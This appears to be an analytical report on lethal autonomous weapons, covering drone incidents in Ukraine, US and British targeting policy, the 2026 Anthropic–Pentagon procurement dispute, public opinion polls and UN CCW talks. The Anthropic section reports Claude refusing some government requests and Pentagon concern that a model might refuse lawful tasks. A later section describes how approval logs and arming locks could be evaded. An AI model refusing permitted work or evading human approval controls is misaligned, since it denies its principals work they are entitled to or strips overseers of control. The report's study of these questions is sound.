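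The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but it did not document a particular attack in which the drone had chosen its own target, and did not identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed. An operator can also fly the drone by remote control, and the manufacturer has said that it attacks only after an operator approves. Wreckage of a Kargu-2 in the desert can therefore show that somebody used one, but not whether anybody was controlling it.

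The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is better because the drones that investigators examined had no way to receive commands and three people certainly died. For the test near Bakhmut, the main evidence is a statement by someone in the industry that nobody was in control. None of the three cases includes a recording of the software selecting a person and attacking. Such recordings may always be rare, since a drone without a link sends nothing back and often destroys its memory on impact. Small Wars Journal warns that this will make violations harder to prove and easier to deny.

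### How many drones one person can supervise

When the link works, one person can watch several drones at once, which matters to an army that is short of pilots. Researchers who study how people work with robots call this number the "fan-out" and estimate it with a simple formula:

Number of drones = (time a drone can be left alone ÷ time each drone needs attention) + 1

Suppose a supervisor needs ten seconds to check a drone's video and can then leave that drone alone for 60 seconds. She can check six other drones in that time, so she can supervise seven in total.

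| Time a drone can be left alone | Attention each drone needs | Drones per supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 10 s | 7 |
| 60 s | 20 s | 4 |
| 20 s | 10 s | 3 |
| Any | Link lost | 0 |

Without a link, a person cannot supervise any drones, however well they fly. The "plus one" in the formula counts the drone the supervisor is looking at, so it does not apply when she cannot see any of them.

Seven drones are also too many if the supervisor's job is to stop mistaken attacks. "Time left alone" then has to mean the time before something happens that she needs to see, not just the time before the drone flies off course. Suppose each drone attacks 20 seconds after it finds a truck. With seven drones, she looks at each for ten seconds and then looks away for 60. If a drone finds its truck in the first 40 of those 60 seconds, the attack is over before she looks back. If the drones find trucks at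 random moments, she will miss more than half of the attacks this way. An alarm could call her to the right screen, but if two went off at once, one drone would have to wait or attack unwatched.

Kokhanovskyy's new company, Aero Center, plans to go well beyond seven. RBC-Ukraine reports that its ALITA air-defence system will have 64 interceptor drones and a crew of two. The interceptors are meant to launch automatically and fly at up to 450 kilometres an hour, while an operator gives the final command to destroy each target. Two operators could plausibly do this against a few intruders at a time. But if all 64 interceptors reached their targets together, each operator would have 32 decisions to make. At ten seconds per decision, that would take more than five minutes, in which time an interceptor at full speed would fly 40 kilometres. To handle a mass attack, the company would need more operators,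 much shorter decisions or automatic fire.

Ukraine already has an interceptor drone, Octopus, which The Cipher Brief describes as built to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. The Cipher Brief argues that waiting for approvals during a mass attack could lead to more deaths. As with Phalanx, the argument is persuasive because the targets carry no people. It would not extend to all of Aero Center's intended targets for ALITA, which include helicopters.

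### The case for autonomy and the chance to cancel

Ukrainian pilots have good reason to want drones that need less piloting. Russia's elite drone unit, Rubicon, hunts drone crews behind the front, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, according to The Cipher Brief. Evacuating a wounded soldier takes one to three days. Front-line units are at only 50 to 60 per cent of their intended strength, and Fedorov disclosed when he became defence minister that 200,000 troops had left without permission. He said Ukraine needed to remove drone operators from the battlefield.

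However, his near-term plan was to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country, with full autonomy as the eventual goal. A pilot in a distant city is much safer from Rubicon and can still refuse to attack. Ukraine has done something similar on the ground, where soldiers in safe places controlled armed robots that held front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025. The danger to pilots therefore supports developing longer-range control links more directly than it supports developing software that selects targets.

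The shortage of soldiers doesn't require it either. RBC-Ukraine reports that ALITA should need 70 to 80 per cent fewer people even though an operator still approves each attack, because most of the reduction comes from automating the launch and flight. People also have to check the results of Ukraine's Avengers software, which can identify up to 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week in video. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts may approve whatever the software shows them. But as with the target lists in Gaza, proper checks are still possible at this volume. Ten people spending two minutes on each item could check all 12,000 in a 40-hour week, though difficult cases would take longer.

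Jamming is the best argument for letting drones attack after losing contact. Keeping the pilot at a distance and automating the flight do not help when no signal can get through. Terminal guidance works if the pilot can see the target before losing contact, and an optical fibre works within its range. Neither helps against a moving launcher that is far behind the jammers and out of any pilot's sight. The only practical alternative to a drone that searches by itself may then be not to attack. If the launcher is about to fire at a city, refusing to send the drone could also kill civilians.

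However, an army that sends the drone cannot cancel the attack if a bus stops beside the launcher. A pilot might also break off an attack after noticing a soldier surrendering or a patrol from her own side. How much protection is lost depends on how often pilots break off attacks for such reasons, and neither army publishes that number. If pilots did so once in every 50 attacks, 1,000 attacks without a link would include 20 that a pilot would have stopped.

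The loss would be smallest in a closely watched part of the front that civilians have left, if the software attacked only military vehicles and stopped searching after a few minutes. The test near Bakhmut may have taken place in such an area, but software that attacks soldiers on foot has to tell a fighter from a wounded man. The argument for autonomous search is very weak in a city. A petrol station doesn't move, so an army could have watched it first to check who was there. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that once a drone is out of contact, only decisions made before launch can count as human control, and a prosecutor may struggle to prove that a commander intended deaths he could not foresee.

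According to The Cipher Brief, most drones in Ukraine still use autonomy for the final approach to a target, for navigation or to avoid collisions, and not to select targets independently. Autonomous guidance on the final approach overcomes much of the jamming while a person still chooses the target, so armies lose relatively little by not automating that choice. They do lose some capability, which is why both sides are testing drones with more autonomy.

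The chance to cancel an attack also protects civilians only if the operator wants to spare them. Russia attacked other petrol stations that summer. One strike, in Dnipropetrovsk Oblast, killed three people, including an eight-year-old, according to ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026). The UN's human rights monitors counted at least 293 civilians killed by Russian strikes in June 2026. With a video link, the operators who sent the drone to Zaporizhzhia might have seen people beside the station, but they had already chosen to attack a place where drivers stop for fuel.

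## US and British policy on who must decide to fire

Ukraine reportedly forbids software to choose whom to attack. The United States has no such ban, although US officials often talk as if it does. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Both versions, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), require weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

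### What the directive requires

The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 white paper, the US government called it a flexible term, because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a sailor watching a gun that shoots down missiles needs less control over each shot than the pilot of an armed drone above a town. But outsiders have no way to tell when a weapon falls short of such a flexible standard. A commander can exercise the judgement hours before the attack, by choosing the area and the type of target, so a weapon can meet the standard with a human in, on or out of the loop.

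The 2023 revision did not change this. An official called it "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapon System Directive* (2023). The Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, noted that the Pentagon had again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) described the revision as a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

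The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of a single target. A type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count as a specific group, so a drone ordered to attack any rocket launcher it finds is autonomous, even if a supervisor can stop it.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less firm for missiles that find their target only after launch. These count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the missile's sensor will detect only the chosen targets. If a crew fires one at a clearing where they saw a launcher ten minutes ago, and a lorry has since parked there, the missile may hit the lorry, which nobody selected, and still count as semi-autonomous.

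Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before US forces field them. Across the two reviews, the officials would have to verify that a launcher-hunting drone keeps to the time and area its commander intends, that its design accounts for the risk to anyone who is not a target, and that it has performed reliably in realistic tests. If the drone cannot finish an attack within its limits, it must break off or get an operator's input, so a drone without a radio link must break off. Lawyers must also review the weapon.

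Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they fire at equipment, not people. The 2023 text added an exemption for supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

| Weapon | US category | Senior review? |
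|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a truck an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| Drone that searches a road for launchers while a supervisor can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The same drone with no link to a supervisor | Autonomous | Yes |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |

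Only the first of these weapons needs a person to select the target. The directive allows US forces to use the ship's gun without a senior review, and to use either version of the drone if the reviewers approve it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but US forces must still follow the law of war. By law, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver and report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

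The directive binds only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### The claim that a human is always in the loop

According to an essay in the American magazine Providence, Pentagon officials have reassured audiences at many events that policy always requires a human in the loop. The essay says this has never been the policy, except for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

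In June 2026, a Pentagon official repeated the claim, saying that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV). But Patriot and Phalanx can both select and fire at targets on their own. The official could answer that the older software in these systems is not AI, or that the critical decision is to switch on automatic mode. Either answer might make the statement technically defensible, but most listeners would take it as a promise that a person approves every attack.

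Journalists have repeated the claim. Defense One, for example, reported that Pentagon policy requires people to select every target. That may describe how commanders use Maven, but the directive contains no such rule for weapons.

### The revisions of 2026

The official was responding to Bloomberg's discovery that in April the Pentagon had quietly changed its doctrine on choosing targets. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

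The doctrine describes a possible future and does not approve any particular weapon. It warns against relying on AI without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. But the Pentagon has not released it, and the only public edition dates from 2018.

President Trump then ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, so a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 wording. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons.

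The memorandum requires AI that respects the chain of command, but it does not call for a human in the loop. A drone that attacks without approval could meet the chain-of-command requirement if a commander had authorised its mission. The memorandum also requires AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. That is closer to having a human on the loop, although the definition does not specify that the correction must come before the drone strikes.

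Some of the disagreement is over definitions. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the existing ones because nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).

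### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Because the directive allows autonomous weapons, a supplier that opposes them has to write its own limits into its contracts, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude. According to Anthropic's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a government-specific usage policy, then insisted on "all lawful uses" in September. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

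Anthropic argued that today's leading AI models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon worried that Claude might refuse a lawful task when commanders needed it. Claude had already refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence, according to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an article on the conservative site PJ Media. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation.

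On 4 March 2026, days after the war with Iran began, Hegseth notified Anthropic that he had designated it a supply-chain risk. He issued separate notices under two procurement laws. Defence contractors could no longer use Anthropic's technology in their work for the Pentagon, even though the military was using the company's tools in operations against Iran.

The wording of the two laws helps explain why the courts reached opposite results. One defines a supply-chain risk narrowly, as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or maliciously subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic under that law on 27 August and found that the government had also violated the company's freedom of speech. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation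 of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The other law covers anyone able to deny, disrupt or manipulate how a system operates. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms by training them into the model, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

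Anthropic asked the court to reconsider on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Lin's decision remained in effect after the appeals ruling, but that ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

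The two courts ruled on procurement law and constitutional rights, and neither had to decide whether software should choose targets. The Pentagon's victory is therefore not a legal endorsement of autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's complaint about suppliers is reasonable, because a commander who depends on a model needs to know in advance what it will refuse, and an elected government can claim more authority than a company to set military policy. The directive also addresses Anthropic's worry about reliability by requiring reviewers to see evidence that a weapon works before US forces field it. If Claude is too unreliable to select targets, a rigorous review should reject it with or without a clause in the contract. The clause would matter if the reviewers were too lenient or the deputy secretary waived the review.

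The June memorandum makes such clauses harder to obtain. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. A supplier that wants a human in the loop can still decline the work, but the Pentagon can then look for another supplier that does not set that condition.

### The British review

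Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report on 1 June, reported that British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets. It did not mention a decision by ministers. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop." Semafor added that other NATO countries were debating whether to relax such constraints.

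The official's prediction is plausible. If Ukrainian investigators are right about the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, Russia has already launched at least one weapon that nobody could call back. American officials reason similarly. The new targeting doctrine cites adversaries' advances in AI, and the June memorandum says competitors are using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

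An enemy's disregard for human approval does not by itself mean that Britain would be worse off keeping people in charge of targets. A missile reaches a ship in the same number of seconds whether an enemy officer approved the launch or software chose the ship. The missile's speed limits the time for a decision, and jamming can stop an approval from arriving, but Britain could face both problems from an enemy that required human approval too.

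An enemy can gain from removing its human operators if that lets it launch more weapons. Suppose Britain has 50 pilots who each fly one drone, and the enemy sends 500 drones that need no pilots. Britain could shoot them down with supervised automatic guns, which fire at equipment, so software would still not choose human targets. It could also automate the flight of 500 drones of its own and still have a person approve each attack. At ten seconds per approval, 50 people could approve 500 attacks in 100 seconds, if the communication links worked and ten seconds was enough to judge each target.

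To support the proposal, the Ministry of Defence would need to identify attacks that the approval step seriously delayed or prevented. In the worked example based on US targeting, removing the approval saved two minutes out of 45. A moving launcher behind heavy jamming is a much stronger case, because requiring approval may mean letting the launcher fire. But that case would more readily justify an exception for such launchers than an end to the general requirement.

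A state's legal duties do not depend on its opponent's conduct, so British forces must distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions even if the enemy does neither. Since international humanitarian law has no explicit rule that a person must approve each attack, Britain could relax a stricter policy without necessarily breaking the law. It would still have to show that a weapon could be used in line with those duties where commanders meant to use it. Human approval also has benefits regardless of what the enemy does, such as giving a pilot the chance to recognise a patrol from her own side.

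The argument is weaker still against armed groups, which rarely fight at machine speed. If insurgents fly a few drones by hand and hide in a village, a commander may be able to watch a house for hours before deciding whether to attack. Letting software decide would save little time and remove a check in a place full of civilians. A group that fires missiles at a warship leaves the crew very little time to respond, but supervised automatic defence can deal with the missiles. A government worried about Russia could therefore relax its rule for certain targets in a war with another state and keep it for operations against insurgents.

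Armed groups can use the same argument. An insurgent commander facing an air force could claim that he cannot wait for a person's approval because his enemy has faster software and more weapons. States that dropped the requirement because their adversaries ignored it would find it hard to reject his reasoning, though he might not have followed the rule even if they had kept it.

### What the public accepts

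Governments that relax these limits may face public opposition, though probably not to military AI in general. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 online survey of 9,000 people by the polling company Ipsos, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses varied in whether they were lethal and how much the AI did alone.

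| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Finding supply routes in satellite images | Recommending evacuation routes in combat | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying targets for future air strikes | Suggesting ways to attack during combat | Detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention |

Support was consistently higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the AI did more by itself. The autonomous system that destroys enemy units had the least support in all nine countries.

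The researchers also found that a belief that AI benefits society best predicted support for the six uses taken together, followed by hawkish views on military force. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the fully autonomous lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were, unexpectedly, more supportive of its military use, and so were Europeans who distrusted Russia. Jungherr and his colleagues suggest that some people may see military AI as a strategic necessity, which would resemble the British official's reasoning.

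The survey is better evidence about the extreme case than about the effect of autonomy alone. It had only one example of each combination, and the examples differ in other ways. Someone might prefer evacuation routes to jamming drones because evacuation saves lives rather than because a human stays in the loop. The sample also leaves out Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Turkey, where people have more direct experience of war or of these weapons.

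None of the six examples described a weapon that attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The results therefore do not show whether people would accept AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring", as the new American targeting doctrine envisages. The survey's questions on lethal autonomy also did not cover whether people would drop their objection if an enemy used such weapons first.

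## The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A government can change its policy on autonomous weapons at any time, so many states want a treaty. They have pursued one mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and India. The parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new rule.

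### From informal meetings to an agreed text

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss the subject and held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) then took over. In 2018 the group agreed that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS adopts 2018 report*.

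In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under one of them, states that develop or acquire such weapons should consider physical and cyber security, the risk of proliferation, and the risk that terrorist groups will obtain the weapons. The principles are not binding, and a state could claim to have followed this one by discussing the risk of theft, even if it then left its weapons unguarded.

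The 2021 review conference failed to open treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel. Two years later the parties gave the expert group until 2026 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days, mostly revising a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. It adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026. The chair had stopped the clock that evening, and delegates finished early the next morning.

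### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The report defines these weapons by what they can do. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before the group adopted the final version that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, and that the group had not accepted proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function.

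Under the UN definition, the Patriot air defense system would count as autonomous even while its crew approved every shot, because it also has an automatic mode.

The definition makes almost the same distinction as the US directive. It excludes a weapon that attacks only a "specific group of targets" chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, but covers one that selects its own targets from a class.

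### Prohibitions taken from existing law

According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report restricts autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, rather than banning the whole class. Under the December 2025 draft, this restriction meant that nobody could use an inherently indiscriminate weapon, make civilians the object of an attack, or use a weapon whose effects they could not anticipate and limit as the law requires.

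International humanitarian law already forbids all of this. Turkey stated for the record that it read "must" in the report as referring only to duties each state already has. The prohibition on unpredictable effects could still be useful, because it gives commanders a reason to ask whether they can predict the effects of a drone that searches by itself. But the final text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, the properties that would help them answer that question. Human Rights Watch says certain states, including Russia and the United States, weakened the report.

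### Approval, supervision or limits before launch

The report requires "control and human judgement" to ensure that attacks comply with the law. It does not appear to require a person to approve each attack, or to watch the weapon and be able to stop it. A commander could meet the requirement by setting limits before launch.

A rule requiring approval of every attack would have been difficult to fit into a text about using weapons that attack without approval, because it would have amounted to a ban on using their autonomy. Requiring supervision was more realistic, and states argued about it until the final week. In 2025, the chair had asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*.

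The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, shows little support for constant supervision. Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, giving the example of air defence against threats that arrive within seconds, when a human could not intervene meaningfully. Israel wanted to reverse the order of "human judgment and control" because the original might suggest continuing control over the weapon. It said people could exercise judgement through a weapon's design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Bangladesh worried that allowing "indirect" control would make human involvement "merely remote or procedural".

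Turkey stated its reading most clearly. On the day of adoption, it recorded its understanding that the text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also took the text to allow autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. Turkey's interpretation does not bind other states. Taken literally, it rules out only a requirement for constant control, so the text could still require a person's approval before each attack. But the chair agreed to record the interpretation, nobody at that meeting objected, and it fits what Singapore and Israel had argued.

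The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the law of war, agrees with Turkey that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It told delegates that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in each specific attack. The ICRC therefore considers limits on where, when and against what a weapon operates compulsory, whereas Canada did not regard the listed measures as obligations that all apply together.

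Suppose a commander sends a drone without a radio link to attack rocket launchers along five kilometres of road for 20 minutes. He could argue that he has anticipated and limited the effects if he has good reason to believe that only military vehicles use the road, but his case is much weaker if buses use it too. Even the December draft, which was more demanding than the adopted report in several respects, would not have required a supervisor. It called for weapons that people could deactivate in time "and/or" that could destroy or deactivate themselves, so a 20-minute timer might have been enough.

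### What the main parties want

The ICRC wants two rules that the group left out. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

The ban on targeting people addresses the fact that it would be very hard for software to judge whether a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. The law protects him from the moment he is. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also warns that police forces could adopt these weapons and that armed groups could acquire or modify them.

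The limit to objects that are military by nature addresses the risk that a target's status changes between launch and attack. An army may lawfully attack a civilian bus while it carries troops, but the bus may be back in civilian service by the time the drone finds it. A tank's status doesn't change in that way. The rule would allow the drone that targets rocket launchers but not one that targets propane tanks, as the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly did. The ban on targeting people would rule out the "Terminator" mode that a Ukrainian drone maker described, since the software attacked soldiers. Neither rule requires an operator to approve an attack, so a drone could still kill the people inside a tank that no one had chosen to attack.

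Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, goes further and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, with restrictions on the rest, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

Russia sees no convincing argument for any new restriction. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that each state should choose its own methods of control. More accurate weapons could spare civilians, which is a reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but it is not a reason to reject limits on where an army uses them.

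The United States proposed more technical work: several years of explaining how existing law applies, small groups of specialists, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Some of this would be useful, since the group had not settled when states must review a weapon again after modifying it. Austria had already argued that another mandate for discussion alone would not resolve the remaining disputes. It wanted the parties to start negotiating a protocol.

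| | Binding treaty? | Autonomous weapons that target people | Autonomous weapons that target objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Yes | Ban | Only objects military by nature, with limits on use |
| Stop Killer Robots | Yes | Ban | Ban if humans cannot meaningfully control them; restrict the rest |
| Austria and other supporters of a treaty | Yes | Views differ | Prohibit some and regulate others |
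| United States | No | Apply existing law | Apply existing law |
| Russia | No | Apply existing law | Apply existing law |

The treaty's supporters disagree about how much to demand. Switzerland would accept a mix of binding and political commitments, while Panama wants a protocol with specific prohibitions. France said a new mandate could be for negotiations but was willing to compromise. A state that supports opening negotiations therefore does not necessarily support requiring a human in the loop, or even the ICRC's two rules.

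### Two more years

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement reported by A News. That vote took place in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes more states than the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 states behind the previous year's resolution, which had asked the CCW parties to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". Neither vote could bind the CCW parties.

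The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed treaty negotiations, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

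The expert group now has two years to draw up an instrument by consensus and recommend what legal force it should have. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

The new mandate goes a little further than the last one, because the group must now produce an instrument and not just its elements. But the states that objected to the word "negotiate" can also object to a binding protocol in 2028. The most likely result under those rules is a political declaration, or a protocol that mostly repeats existing law. The outcome depends more on whether the United States and Russia change their positions than on how many states support a binding protocol.

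Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the CCW, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. They could then adopt stricter rules by vote, but the treaty would not bind states that stayed out. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks, fearing this would deepen divisions. India, South Korea and Russia also want to keep the talks in the CCW. The majority has little leverage there except the threat to leave, which is weaker when some of its own members oppose leaving.

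### Why a rule would be hard to verify

Even a treaty that required a human to approve each attack would be difficult to verify. Suppose an inspector visits a depot with 500 identical drones. In one software setting, a drone that finds a truck waits for an operator to approve the attack, and in another it attacks immediately. The inspector can count the drones but cannot tell which setting their crews will use. If he reads the software and finds an approval step, technicians can still load another version after he leaves.

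A drone with no receiver cannot get an approval or an order to stop after launch, although a person may have chosen its target beforehand. Finding a receiver on a drone does not show whether it waits for approval before attacking.

Defining weapons by capability avoids part of this problem, because an inspector does not need to know which setting an army uses. But the inspector still has to find out what the software can do, and an update could quickly enable an ordinary camera drone to select targets. The limits set before launch are also software settings, so if one drone was set to search five kilometres of road and another of the same model was set to search 50, their wreckage would look the same.

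Turkey, which exports armed drones, stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, proprietary technology or training data. That is understandable, since an enemy who knew how a drone recognised trucks could learn to fool it, but it rules out the most direct form of inspection. The December draft relied on states to investigate their own incidents. A participant in January's consultations complained that the draft borrowed language from the cluster munitions treaty but left out its reporting and transparency duties (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*).

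The law of war generally works without inspectors at weapons depots. The ban on blinding laser weapons has none, but a soldier blinded by a laser is evidence that somebody used one. Investigators also usually establish that an army attacked civilians by examining the attack afterwards. Damage is much less informative about whether an army broke a rule on human approval, because a burnt truck looks the same whether a person or a program chose it as a target.

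### Logs, locks and audits

One proposed remedy is a tamper-resistant log. The operator's control station would record the picture she saw, when she approved the attack and which software version the drone was running. Each record would contain a fingerprint of the previous one, a short code that would change if anybody altered that previous record. To change one record without detection, the army would have to rewrite all the later ones. It could not do that secretly if it had deposited the latest fingerprint with an outside body every day. The fingerprint alone would reveal nothing useful about the operation.

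Such a log could show that an operator approved an attack four seconds after the picture appeared, which would help investigators judge whether approval had become a formality. It would not show what she was thinking, and it would be only as reliable as the equipment that produced it. An army could program the station to enter approvals automatically, or fly some drones from stations that kept no log.

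Random audits would catch careless armies more easily than dishonest ones. If 50 of 1,000 logged attacks had no approval, an auditor who checked 50 of the 1,000 at random would have a more than 90% chance of finding at least one of them. If the army had left those 50 attacks out of the log, the auditor would need a separate list of attacks, compiled from wreckage, satellite images and witnesses, to notice that any were missing.

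A lock on the warhead would be harder to evade. The detonator would arm only after receiving a coded approval for one target, and inspectors could test a sample of drones by trying to arm them without the code. The operator could send the code before jamming cut the link, so the drone could still guide itself through the final approach. But a program at the control station could issue codes automatically, and technicians could rewire a cheap drone's detonator.

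Logs and locks would be most useful to an army that wanted to prove its restraint to allies or a court. They would make cheating harder for other armies but would not prevent it. States removed the reference to traceability, the ability to reconstruct what a system did, which was one of the few places in the text where a duty to keep logs could have fitted.

### What the texts contain on armed groups

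The talks have focused on states, but several provisions touch armed groups. One is the 2019 principle on terrorist acquisition, and most of the others appear in the December 2025 draft. The draft applied international humanitarian law to civil wars as well as wars between states, and placed obligations on "States, parties to armed conflict and individuals". Parties to a conflict include armed groups, although a CCW protocol might not legally bind them. The draft also required states to prevent and suppress violations by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. That could cover an arms dealer or a workshop that builds drones for insurgents, but a government can do little in territory that insurgents control.

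Under the most relevant clause, which dealt with supply, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. They could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson reports that some participants called this exception a loophole.

On 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph that was almost certainly a later version of this clause. In another transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Austria described the paragraph as covering "manufacturing and other issues". The chair explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. He suggested the matter could return in future negotiations. Armenia said it would have welcomed language on transfer and on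 diversion, which is when weapons reach someone other than the intended user.

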